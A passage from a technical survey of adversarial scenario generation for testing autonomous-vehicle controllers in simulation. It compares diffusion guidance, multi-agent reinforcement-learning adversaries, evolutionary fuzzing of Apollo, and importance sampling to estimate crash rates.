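|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 tokens (standard) | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 tokens | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 tokens | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |
| 20 tokens, no avoidability check | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 | 0.501 |
| 20 tokens, simpler attention mechanism | 79.3% | 72.0% | 0.205 | 0.519 |

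Raising the limit from 10 to 20 tokens nearly quadruples the collision rate with almost no loss of realism. Raising it from 20 to 50 adds only three points to the collision rate and triples the speed mismatch. The best limit probably depends on how finely the designers divide the accelerations and turning rates, so it may not suit another model. Removing the avoidability check lowers the solution rate by 34 points but hardly changes the mismatches, so a series of ordinary-looking moves can still lead to an unavoidable crash.

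### When the tested vehicle's safety cancels the attack

Some diffusion methods also generate the tested vehicle's motion. If the vehicle escapes the attack, the generated motion can show that the attack was avoidable and serve as a training example for a planner. But *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attack can fail if both vehicles share one objective.

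In the cut-in, let $s$ be the gap between the adversary's position $x_{\text{adv}}$ and the tested vehicle's position $x_{\text{test}}$ behind it. The attack term of the cost favours a short gap, and the safety term $J_{\text{safe}}$ favours a long one. Because the safety term depends only on the gap, its slopes for the two vehicles are equal and opposite:

$$s=x_{\text{adv}}-x_{\text{test}},\qquad \frac{\partial J_{\text{safe}}}{\partial x_{\text{adv}}}=-\frac{\partial J_{\text{safe}}}{\partial x_{\text{test}}}$$

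The safety term therefore pushes the adversary forwards as hard as it pushes the tested vehicle back. The program can satisfy the term by moving the adversary away, which removes the attack that the tested vehicle was supposed to avoid.

Another problem arises if the program optimises the attack while the tested vehicle is already responding, because the adversary keeps adjusting to that response. A planned tight cut-in can then become a collision with any driver who did not react in advance.

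Zeng and colleagues solve both problems by giving every requirement an owner, the only vehicle that the requirement can move. The requirement may take account of other vehicles, but its gradient doesn't reach them. The program starts from a generated or recorded scene and proceeds in a fixed order:

1. It changes the adversary's path while the tested vehicle keeps its original path.
2. It finds the moment when the attack becomes visible. For a braking car ahead, this is when the car has slowed at more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds.
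3. It holds the tested vehicle to its original path for another 0.6 seconds, as a reaction time.
4. It generates the tested vehicle's response with the adversary's path fixed.
5. It checks both paths against the same requirements and marks the scene as accepted or rejected.

A language model writes the requirements from a description such as "the lead vehicle brakes suddenly". A separate program checks that each requirement has a valid owner and that the tested vehicle can't respond to the attack before the attack is visible. It sends any errors back to the language model to correct.

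Zeng and colleagues compare their method with several others that handle control of the tested vehicle and the adversary differently. OMEGA alternates between improving the tested vehicle's path and the adversary's. AnchorDrive has a language model drive both vehicles, then regenerates the scene with diffusion. CounterScene, like Pal and colleagues' system, guides one adversary while the tested planner drives.

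| Method | Vehicles the objective moves | Version of the tested vehicle under attack | What decides whether a scene counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG and CTG++ | All guided vehicles | Already reacting | Nothing |
| STRIVE | All vehicles | As driven by the planner | Whether a safe path exists |
| AnchorDrive | All vehicles | Already reacting | A language model |
| OMEGA | Tested vehicle and adversary in turn | Already reacting | Nothing |
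| CounterScene | Adversary only | As driven by the planner | Nothing |
| Zeng and colleagues | Only the owner of each requirement | Not yet reacting | The written requirements |

STRIVE moves every vehicle but avoids the conflict by searching for the attack first and the escape afterwards. Methods that let the planner drive the tested vehicle also avoid the conflict, but they don't produce an escape path.

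### How much the separation helps

Zeng and colleagues made 400 attempts to generate cut-ins and sudden braking on nuScenes and CommonRoad scenes. Separate checking code counted a scene as valid if the threat was real, the tested vehicle (whose motion was also generated) avoided it, and the adversary stayed on the road and clear of other traffic. Their method succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 57% for a conventional weighted objective that they tuned separately for each type of attack. The lead was larger on CommonRoad, at 28 percentage points for braking and 14 for cut-ins, than on nuScenes, where it was six points for each.

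Letting each requirement move both vehicles again cut the success rate from 71% to 1%. Solving for both vehicles at the same time, while each requirement still moved only one of them, lowered it only to 66%. But the adversary then hit the unreacting tested vehicle in 41% of cut-ins, compared with at most 1% before. The conventional objective reached 57%, so careful weighting can also prevent much of the cancellation, but the tuning took 480 runs and each new type of attack would need more.

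A valid scene may still be easy. In half of the valid braking scenes on nuScenes, the tested vehicle needed only 0.5 m/s² of braking or less, because the program makes the smallest change that meets the requirements. Adding a stricter requirement raised the median braking needed to 2.0 m/s² and lowered the share of valid scenes from 73% to 64%. Flow Planner, a learned planner, failed in 42% of these harder scenes, compared with 13% of the easier versions.

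Zeng and colleagues also tested coverage with a list of 37 pre-crash types from the US road safety agency. Sixteen of these involve another road user and can be staged with the public data. The method produced at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16. Those 11 types account for 46.9% of all crashes, but four of them had only one valid attempt. Junctions were particularly difficult, often because the written requirements confined a turning or crossing adversary to the tested vehicle's road.

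### Replanning, running time and scene length

CTG and SaFeR replan every half second. If a tested vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² just after an update, it will be 1 m behind its expected position at the next one, a modest error when the gap is 12 m. Guidance at every simulation step, as in Pal and colleagues' system, reduces the error but takes more computation. Their model uses 20 denoising steps per simulation step, so 20 seconds of driving at ten simulation steps per second takes 4,000 denoising steps. CTG needs the same number because it makes two plans per second, each with 100 denoising steps.

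Li, Ge and colleagues measured about 0.86 seconds per decision when their 100-step model controlled the tested vehicle. At two decisions per simulated second, 20 seconds of driving would take about 34 seconds to compute. That is too slow for a real car, but a simulation doesn't have to run in real time.

STRIVE takes six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles. One run of Zeng and colleagues' program takes 194 seconds on a single processor thread. The program processed 612 scenes per hour on a graphics card by handling 25 at once, with up to five starting versions of each, not counting the time to generate those versions.

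STRIVE's scenes last only eight seconds, of which the search can change six, and Zeng and colleagues' last only five. CTG's run for 20 seconds, but an average of 30% of vehicles in its unguided traffic crashed or left the road. At that rate, a scene of 50 vehicles would have about 15 failures unrelated to any attack. A tester therefore needs to run a long scene without the adversary first, to see how many failures the model produces by itself.

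### Dependence on the training maps

The methods in this section mostly use recorded scenes, and only some of their steered vehicles react during a test.

| Method | Vehicles steered | Reaction during a run | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | All background vehicles | None; the search revises paths between runs | nuScenes |
| CTG | Any or all | Yes | nuScenes |
| Pal and colleagues | One adversary | Yes | nuPlan |
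| SaFeR | One adversary | Yes | Waymo, nuPlan |
| Li, Ge and colleagues | One or more nearby vehicles | Yes | CARLA |
| Guo and colleagues | A selected few | Yes | nuScenes, nuPlan |
| Zeng and colleagues | One adversary, then the tested vehicle | None; the adversary's path is fixed | nuScenes, CommonRoad |

Tests of two of these methods provide some evidence of how learned traffic transfers to new places. SaFeR's traffic model, trained only on Waymo data, scored 0.77 for realism on Waymo scenes and 0.68 on nuPlan. The map-related part of the score fell most, from 0.87 to 0.73. The datasets themselves differ, so unfamiliar roads may not explain the whole drop. The collision rate under SaFeR's attacks was 76% on both datasets.

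Guo and colleagues moved their system from nuScenes to nuPlan without retraining. Their realism score rose from 0.74 to 0.90, but so did the share of runs in which a vehicle left the road, from 0.14% to 1.69%. The score compares statistics of motion such as speed and acceleration, so a car that drives smoothly off an unfamiliar road can still score well.

Learned planners can fail often on imported maps. Zeng and colleagues used a planner trained on nuPlan to create the tested vehicle's original path on CommonRoad, and it collided or left the road in 37% of the scenes before they added an attack. Most of these failures were on hand-made maps and maps from SUMO, the kind a tester is likely to have after converting their own junction. A planner that tries many candidate paths, with no learned model of traffic, had to be excluded in only 5% of cases.

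## Finding failures by reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

A tester without a learned traffic model can still search for failures if a simulator can run the controller and record what happened. With reinforcement learning, the adversary is a driving policy that begins with random actions and learns which ones make the tested vehicle fail. The trained policy can then react in new runs. Evolutionary search produces a list of scenarios rather than a policy. It keeps a set of complete scenarios, makes small changes to the most dangerous ones and runs them again, as AdvSim's genetic algorithm did with paths.

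### What the adversary observes, does and earns

Researchers first used adaptive stress testing, an early form of adversarial reinforcement learning, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended it to driving, with a car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h). The adversaries were one or two pedestrians rather than vehicles. The car's controller was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car in front.

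At each step, the learning program observes every pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. It then chooses six numbers per pedestrian, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. A failure can therefore come from the pedestrian's behaviour, from bad sensing or from both. The reward for each step is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian}\\ -10000-1000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a collision}\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

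Here $d$ is the final distance between the car and the closest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how far the chosen action is from an average pedestrian's, in standard deviations. The large penalty makes almost any collision score better than none, and the distance term rewards moving pedestrians closer to the car in early attempts that don't yet produce a collision. Among collisions, those with the most ordinary pedestrian actions score best. This is useful because a controller that hits someone walking normally needs fixing more urgently than one that hits someone who runs at the car.

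The reward only roughly approximates probability, though. Suppose one attack deviates from average by ten standard deviations in a single step, and another by one standard deviation in each of ten steps. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, the second is far more likely. But the penalty is 2.4 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so the sudden, less likely attack earns the higher reward.

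Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions. In all three test scenes, deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur. In the first scene, it took 0.8 million simulator steps. The figure given for tree search is 491 million, which is the average for one run multiplied by 100 to represent the number of runs needed for confidence. In the second scene, a single run of tree search found a collision in about 18,500 steps, while deep reinforcement learning took 0.8 million.

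In the second scene, the pedestrian crosses at almost constant speed and the car hits them, because the controller ignores pedestrians until they step into the road. This is a real fault with an obvious remedy. In the other two scenes, a pedestrian turns towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) confirm in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same kinds. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

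### Making the attack more natural

An adversary rewarded only for danger can produce strange crashes. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of vehicles colliding head-on and even rear to rear. The team therefore replaced a simple bell curve with a model of human driving.

This model learned by imitation, with one network driving while another tried to distinguish its actions from those of human drivers. The model then scores how natural each of the adversary's actions is, and this score becomes part of the reward. The recordings of human drivers came from NGSIM, a highway dataset, and INTERACTION, an urban one. The simulator was highway-env, a lightweight program for reinforcement-learning research.

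*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulator, with Hao and colleagues' method as its baseline. A user describes a scene in words, and a language model retrieves similar scenes built from INTERACTION recordings and writes a structured description of the new one. A program turns this description into simulator code. The adversary then learns to attack using PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

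PCASim's adversary caused collisions in 70.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then froze the adversary and trained the tested vehicle to avoid it, which lowered the rate to 39.9%. They describe the number of timeouts as stable, but the total across the four tested manoeuvres rose from 12 to 29. Some of the avoided collisions may therefore be runs that the vehicle did not finish. The vehicle also trained against the same frozen adversary, so it may have learned to handle one opponent rather than dangerous traffic in general.

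### A dial for attack strength

A very strong adversary makes every controller fail, and a very weak one makes none fail, so neither helps a tester to compare controllers. ExamPPO, a method that Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, published in July 2025, trains one adversary that can attack at different strengths. The strength is a number $\alpha$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, which appears in the adversary's observations and in its reward:

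$$r=\sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}}+\cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}}+\omega_p\,r_{\text{penalty}}+\omega_c\,r_{\text{collision}}$$

The first term rewards interference, such as slowing the tested vehicle almost to a stop, braking hard within 6 m of it or blocking its way. The second rewards the adversary's own progress. The penalty discourages leaving the road, and $\omega_p$ and $\omega_c$ are fixed weights. Increasing $\alpha$ shifts weight from progress to interference. The adversary can only slow down, keep its speed or speed up, but it chooses during the run and can respond to the tested vehicle.

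Guo, Xu and colleagues trained it at five strengths and tested three controllers. One controller follows geometric rules. The other two learned to drive by PPO, and one of them has a memory of earlier steps. The table shows how often the tested vehicle collided.

| Strength (share of maximum $\alpha$) | Rule-based | PPO | PPO with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
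| 50% | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 70% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Results change abruptly as the strength increases. Between 50% and 70%, all three controllers go from surviving most runs to surviving almost none. Part of the earlier jump probably comes from the collision term, which deducts a point for a collision at the two lowest strengths and adds a point at the other three. To rank these controllers, a tester would need more settings between 30% and 70%.

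The mild settings also expose a weakness in the controller with memory, which collides in 30% of runs when the adversary is hardly attacking. The plain PPO controller never collides at that setting but completes only 62% of its tasks.

The same setting can also produce different levels of difficulty. In a separate experiment at a junction without signals, a PPO controller collided in 96% of runs at the 50% setting. The rate was 42% without the attention mechanism that helps the adversary focus on relevant features of the scene.

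### From one learning adversary to several

If several adversaries earn a reward whenever the tested vehicle crashes, their simplest strategy is to all drive into it. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained two such adversaries in AirSim, Microsoft's 3D simulator, on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The tested vehicle followed a recorded path by simple rules and kept its distance from the closest vehicle. It failed in every run, but each adversary also failed in about 98% of runs.

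To prevent mass suicide attacks, Wachi gives each adversary a personal reward for driving quickly and staying on course, in addition to the attack reward. An adversary that crashes loses the personal reward. This stopped the mass suicide attacks, but it also nearly stopped all attacks, since the tested vehicle's failure rate fell to 6.9%. Three further changes raised the failure rate again.

| Version | Tested vehicle fails, one adversary | Tested vehicle fails, two adversaries | Each adversary fails, two adversaries |
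|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicles | 3.4% | 5.2% | 2–3% |
| Attack reward only | 98.0% | 100% | 98% |
| Attack and personal reward | 5.4% | 6.9% | 3% |
| Attack reward spread over the run | 42.3% | 56.7% | 2% |
| Also identifies who contributed | 65.6% | 69.2% | 3% |
| Also stores failed runs separately | 78.1% | 84.5% | 3% |

The simulator reports a failure only at the end of a run, so the adversary gets no signal showing which of its many actions caused it. In the first change, Wachi spreads the attack reward over the run, with more for the steps in which the adversary was close to the tested vehicle. This works for a car that cuts in and brakes, but a car far ahead that started a chain of braking would earn very little, because the measure uses distance alone.

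The second change divides credit for a failure among the adversaries. If both earn the same reward, an adversary that did nothing learns to keep doing nothing. After a failure, Wachi's program reruns the scene with one adversary at a time. If the tested vehicle still fails, that adversary could have caused the failure alone. The program then tries pairs of the remaining adversaries, and gives a smaller weight to those that cause a failure only as part of a pair. This takes at most three reruns per failure with two adversaries, but could take more than 1,200 with all 49 background vehicles in the earlier cut-in scene.

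The third change deals with the rarity of failures. Wachi stores failed and safe runs separately and draws training examples from both, so safe runs don't dominate the training data. Dense reinforcement learning addresses the same problem by training only on safety-critical moments.

In the table, the failure rate with a single adversary rose from 42.3% to 65.6% when contributors were identified. This is hard to explain, because a lone adversary has nobody to share credit with, so identifying contributors should make little difference. Results may vary a lot between training runs, in which case the table's estimates of each change's effect are less precise than they appear.

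Training several adversaries at once also makes learning harder, because the best action for each one changes as the others learn. Suppose one adversary learns to occupy the left lane because its partner usually brakes ahead of the tested vehicle. If the partner then learns to do something else, blocking the left lane no longer works, and the first adversary's past experience becomes misleading. Wachi uses an algorithm called MADDPG, in which a network evaluates the adversaries' actions during training based on what every vehicle observed and did. The network can therefore distinguish actions that failed because they were bad from those that failed because the partner changed. Each adversary still drives using only its own observations.

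Training the controller at the same time adds another agent whose behavior keeps changing. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* warns that such joint training can become unstable and that the attacker may settle on unrealistic patterns. Wachi avoids this by keeping the controller fixed.

### Twelve vehicles with one policy

*An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains 12 adversaries at once. They share one policy network, so all of them learn from each one's experience. In the tests, 15 background vehicles ran this policy on a 2.4 km, four-lane highway that the team built for CARLA.

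The policy has two modes. A background vehicle far from the tested vehicle drives normally. Once it comes within 22.5 m ahead or behind, and within two lanes on either side, it tries to reduce the space the tested vehicle can use. If $n$ vehicles are inside this area, vehicle $i$ earns

$$r_i=r_{\text{ind},i}+\frac{r_{\text{coop}}}{n}$$

The individual part of the reward encourages competent driving and deducts 3 points for a collision. The cooperative part rewards the group for shrinking the gap in front of the tested vehicle and the gaps in the lanes beside it. For example, if a car ahead slows and the gap falls from 20 m to 15 m, the group earns (20² − 15²)/4000 = 0.044 points, or 0.015 each for three vehicles. The same change in a neighbouring lane earns ten times as much, so the reward strongly favours blocking the lanes the tested vehicle could escape into.

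Splitting the reward equally is simpler than Wachi's reruns, but it rewards vehicles that contributed nothing. The shared policy probably limits this problem, because if it led vehicles to rely on the others, all 12 would do so and none would be rewarded.

The traffic was trained against a planner based on game theory. In 500 rounds against that planner, it produced 206 crashes and 223 near-crashes, which Wu and colleagues define as a time to collision below 0.5 seconds. Their earlier learned traffic produced 104 crashes and 41 near-crashes, and a rule-based model produced 62 crashes and 67 near-crashes. One round can contain more than one event, so the new traffic's 429 events occurred in at most 86% of rounds.

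Wu and colleagues credit the increase to cooperation, but neither baseline was trying to attack, so the comparison shows only that hostile traffic is more dangerous than ordinary traffic. To measure the effect of cooperation, they would need a baseline of adversaries that attack without a shared reward.

### Surrounding the tested vehicle

*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. By default, it trains three adversaries to surround the tested vehicle. To save time, it trains them on an empty plane with no roads, where vehicles can move freely, which takes about 15 minutes. During the test itself, a set of rules turns the learned movements into manoeuvres such as braking or changing lanes.

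When an adversary reaches a suitable position, it switches to a scripted pattern based on real pre-crash situations. For instance, an adversary in the next lane cuts in and then brakes, slows down or changes lanes again. This pattern starts when the adversary is no more than 3.5 m ahead. If the tested vehicle were 5 m/s faster than the adversary, as in the original cut-in, it would hit the adversary within 0.7 seconds.

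Liang and Zheng tested this in MetaDrive on six types of road and a mixture of them, with 200 runs per test and five repetitions. They counted a violation only if at least two surrounding vehicles had contributed to a crash or to a dangerous manoeuvre by the tested vehicle. The table shows the violation rates on four-lane roads with the Intelligent Driver Model as the controller.

| Road | MARL-OT | Separate learners | Genetic algorithm | Random |
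|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| T-junction | 11.1% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Merge | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Average of all seven | 11.4% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Cooperation made no difference at the merge, where the narrowing road already forces vehicles together. It seems to help elsewhere, although the scripted patterns may explain part of the advantage. Liang and Zheng say that the separate learners used the same rules for converting movements into manoeuvres, but they don't mention giving those learners the patterns.

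The genetic algorithm did hardly better than chance, probably because of how it scored scenarios. A scenario earned 20 points if it caused a violation, with no stated credit for coming close, so the algorithm had nothing to guide its search until the first violation appeared. The result is weak evidence about how well evolutionary search would work with a better scoring rule.

MARL-OT also shows how a safety rule can create an absurd attack. Adversaries must brake when they get too close to another vehicle. In one run, two of them crashed into each other, and a third crept towards the crashed vehicles because the rule kept making it brake. It seemed to the people who reviewed the scene to be deliberately blocking the tested vehicle.

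### How scenarios evolve

*ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) combines evolutionary search with vehicles that react. It uses the LGSVL simulator to test Apollo 8.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, with all its modules running.

AdvFuzz stores a scenario as three groups of values. The first contains the tested vehicle's start and destination, the second contains the adversaries' starting positions, and the third contains the weather and time of day. By default there is one adversary per lane. The search begins with random scenarios and then repeats four steps:

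1. It mutates a scenario by changing one value, such as the amount of rain or one car's starting position.
2. It crosses two scenarios by swapping part of one group, for example the positions of the last two cars.
3. It runs the new scenarios and scores each one on how far the tested vehicle ended from its destination, how close it came to another vehicle and how close it came to a line it must not cross.
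4. It selects the best scenarios, old and new, for the next round.

AdvFuzz ranks scenarios by comparing them on all three scores. Suppose the tested vehicle reaches its destination in three scenarios. In A, it comes within 1 m of a car and 2 m of a forbidden line. In B, the distances are 3 m and 0.1 m, and in C, they are 4 m and 2.5 m. A and B are more dangerous than C on both distances, so C ranks lower. A is more dangerous than B on one distance and less dangerous on the other, so they rank equally. Among tied scenarios, AdvFuzz selects those whose scores differ most from the rest, to keep the set varied. If five rounds pass without improvement, it restarts with new random scenarios.

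The adversaries decide how to drive during the run, so the stored scenario does not specify this. Each one checks where the tested vehicle is and picks a manoeuvre from a short decision tree. If the tested vehicle is directly behind, the adversary slows down. If it is behind in the left lane, the adversary either continues straight or moves left in front of it. The adversary plans its speed so that the two would meet if the tested vehicle held its current speed. Once the manoeuvre is complete, it chooses again.

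### Preset manoeuvres against reacting vehicles

AV-Fuzzer, an earlier evolutionary method, searches over manoeuvres that it fixes before each run, such as a lane change three seconds in. Like the other fixed attacks, these manoeuvres can change only between runs.

Lu and colleagues ran AdvFuzz, AV-Fuzzer and three other methods three times each, for 12 hours per run, on a two-lane road from a San Francisco map. Violations include collisions, crossing forbidden lines and failing to reach the destination.

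| Method | Scenarios run | Violations | Tested vehicle at fault | Types of at-fault violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 900 | 92 | 5 | 2 |
| NSGAII-DT | 922 | 211 | 13 | 2 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 566 | 260 | 37 | 5 |
| AutoFuzz | 917 | 163 | 28 | 6 |
| AdvFuzz | 708 | 540 | 470 | 10 |

AdvFuzz completed about one scenario a minute, so the reacting vehicles did not slow the search much. On a four-lane highway with four adversaries, it found 233 at-fault violations and four more types of violation.

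The tested vehicle was judged at fault in 87% of AdvFuzz's violations and 14% of AV-Fuzzer's, but a program assigned fault for AdvFuzz, while two of the paper's authors did so by hand for the other methods. The program assigns fault to an adversary that is still changing lanes, and to the tested vehicle if it hits the rear of an adversary that has finished. It doesn't check how much room the finished lane change left the tested vehicle.

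DoppelTest, from *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, handles fault differently by running the driving system under test in every vehicle. No vehicle is programmed to cause a crash, so a collision between two of them almost certainly means at least one copy of the software drove badly. This resembles self-play, in which copies of a driving policy learn by driving among each other, but here the software does not learn.

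Its weakness is that the other vehicles behave only as the software does, so if the software never makes a late, aggressive cut-in, neither will they. Computing power also limits the number of vehicles, because each one runs its own copy of a complete driving system, whereas an AdvFuzz adversary needs only a small decision tree.

### Counting failures without counting duplicates

The methods report their results in different units, so their totals can't form a ranking.

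| Method | Adversaries | Driving software tested | Roads | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | 1–2 pedestrians | Modified Intelligent Driver Model | One crosswalk | 0.8–1 million simulator steps | A collision in each of three scenes |
| PCASim | One vehicle | Learned controller | INTERACTION scenes | Several runs per manoeuvre | Collisions in 71% of runs |
| ExamPPO | One vehicle | One rule-based and two learned controllers | Junction, merge and highway | 200,000 training steps per road type | Collisions in 0–100% of runs |
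| Wachi | 1–2 vehicles | Rule-based path follower | AirSim coastal road | 1,000 test runs | Failures in 78–85% of runs |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 vehicles | Game-theory planner | Purpose-built highway | 500 test rounds | 429 crashes and near-crashes |
| MARL-OT | Three vehicles | Intelligent Driver Model, PPO | MetaDrive roads | 200 runs, five times | Violations in 9–46% of runs |
| AV-Fuzzer | At least two vehicles | Apollo | San Francisco map | 12 hours | Five types of at-fault violation |
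| AdvFuzz | Two or four vehicles | Apollo | San Francisco map | 12 hours per road | 10 and 14 types of at-fault violation |

Only the last two rows give the number of distinct failures. This matters because both kinds of search tend to find the same failure repeatedly. An evolutionary search that finds a crash keeps that scenario and makes slightly altered copies, many of which lead to a crash for the same reason. A learning adversary that finds a reliable attack gets the most reward by repeating it.

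AdvFuzz found almost 13 times as many at-fault violations as AV-Fuzzer but only twice as many types, averaging 47 violations per type. Having many examples of the same type may help a developer locate the fault, but a single repair could prevent all the violations of that type.

Even the types may contain duplicates. In two of AdvFuzz's ten types, Apollo mistakes two collided vehicles for one and then hits them. Lu and colleagues count these types separately because the crashes begin differently, but a single perception fault could explain both.

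A search can also find many violations and still miss some faults. Suppose a controller has six faults, one of which causes 95% of the violations and the others 1% each. After 100 violations, the chance of having seen a given rare fault is only 63%. A tester would learn more by repairing the common fault and running the search again, or by plotting the number of new failure types over time to see whether the search is still finding any.

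## Ordinary traffic that turns adversarial at rare moments

A search for failures can show that a controller crashes, but not how often it would crash on the road. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed test traffic meant to measure that rate. Its vehicles behave like real drivers almost all the time. At a few critical moments, the simulation program makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, then corrects the crash count for the change.

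The correction method is importance sampling. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to single lane changes, and *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) treated testing whole driving systems as estimating the probability of a rare event. In 2021, Feng, Yan and colleagues extended importance sampling to continuous highway traffic.

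### Measuring how people drive

Feng, Yan and colleagues used recordings from instrumented cars in two University of Michigan programmes. They selected daytime highway driving on dry roads at 20–40 m/s, which gave 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. They sorted the data into six situations, such as following another car or cutting in. For each situation, they counted how often drivers took each of 33 actions: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s².

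Once per simulated second, the simulation picks an action for every background vehicle at random, weighted by how often drivers take each action in that situation. If 1 driver in 10,000 would cut in from a given position, a simulated vehicle there does so with the same probability. These frequencies depend on the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles, so the traffic reacts to the tested vehicle. Over about 20,000 km of simulated driving, the distributions of speeds and gaps were very similar to the recorded ones.

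### Why altering every vehicle fails

Making all the traffic a little more dangerous is impractical because the number of possible action combinations grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. If each vehicle chooses among 33 actions every second, two vehicles have 33² = 1,089 joint actions per second, and ten have 33¹⁰, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. Over ten seconds, the ten vehicles have about 10¹⁵² possible sequences.

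The correction also becomes unreliable, because every altered action multiplies the weight of the run by another factor. Feng, Yan and colleagues cite a lower bound on the variance of the estimate:

$$\sigma^2 \ge P(A)^2\left(e^{D}-1\right)$$

Here $P(A)$ is the crash probability, and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the altered traffic is from the ideal traffic for this measurement. $D$ grows in proportion to the number of altered actions; suppose each adds 0.1. With one altered action, the bound implies that a standard error of 10% requires at least about 11 runs. With ten vehicles altered for ten seconds (100 actions), $D$ is 10, and the same precision requires at least 2.2 million runs.

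Plain counting doesn't have this problem, but ordinary traffic produces too few crashes to count. Feng, Yan and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, using importance sampling for the few actions that matter and leaving all the others at their natural frequencies. This suits traffic because most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries.

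### Choosing the vehicle and the manoeuvre

At each step, the program estimates how dangerous every possible action of every nearby vehicle would be. The challenge of an action is the probability that it leads to a crash with the tested vehicle. Multiplying this by the action's natural frequency gives its criticality:

$$V(u_i\mid s)=P(u_i\mid s)\times P(A_i\mid s,u_i)$$

Here $s$ is the current traffic situation, $u_i$ is an action of vehicle $i$, and $A_i$ is a crash between vehicle $i$ and the tested vehicle. If the cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and half of such cut-ins cause a crash, its criticality is 0.00005. An action that no driver takes has zero criticality, however dangerous.

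The program can't compute the challenge exactly because it treats the tested controller as a black box. It estimates the challenge using a surrogate driver that combines the Intelligent Driver Model with a standard lane-changing rule. For car-following, reinforcement learning estimates the chance that each acceleration eventually causes the surrogate to crash. For lane changes, the program predicts the surrogate's next action and looks up the danger of the resulting car-following situation.

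It then adds up the criticality of each vehicle's actions. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary for that step, provided the total exceeds a threshold. If no vehicle exceeds it, all of them drive normally. The adversary's new action probabilities are a mixture:

$$q(u\mid s)=\varepsilon\,P(u\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u\mid s)}{\sum_{u'}V(u'\mid s)}$$

The first part is natural driving, and the second weights actions by their criticality. If the cut-in is the adversary's only dangerous action, the fraction is 1 for the cut-in and 0 for everything else. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.9, the cut-in's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1, or about 1 in 10. Feng, Yan and colleagues tried lower values of $\varepsilon$, from 0.1 to 0.5, which make attacks more frequent. Keeping some natural driving in the mixture guards against errors in the surrogate, because every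 action real drivers take remains possible.

### Correcting the crash count

The crash probability in natural traffic is a sum over all possible runs $x$, each with natural probability $P(x)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$, the run's probability in the altered traffic, doesn't change the sum, but it turns it into an average over altered runs:

$$P(A)=\sum_x P(A\mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\ \approx\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}_A(x_i)\,W(x_i),\qquad W(x_i)=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

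The indicator $\mathbb{1}_A$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight $W$ is the product of one ratio for each critical moment $k$. All other actions have the same probability in both kinds of traffic, so their probabilities cancel.

In the example, each crash after a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If 1,000 runs produce 50 crashes, the estimated crash probability in natural traffic is 50 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.00005 per run, or 1 in 20,000. Simulating natural traffic directly would take about a million runs to produce 50 crashes. This calculation assumes that each run has one critical moment and that crashes occur only after cut-ins.

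The method can also measure how well a controller stays out of danger. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* gives the example of a car that avoids lingering in another vehicle's blind spot and so has fewer vehicles cut in on it. A test that starts with the cut-in can't show whether the car would have avoided it.

### The 2021 highway results

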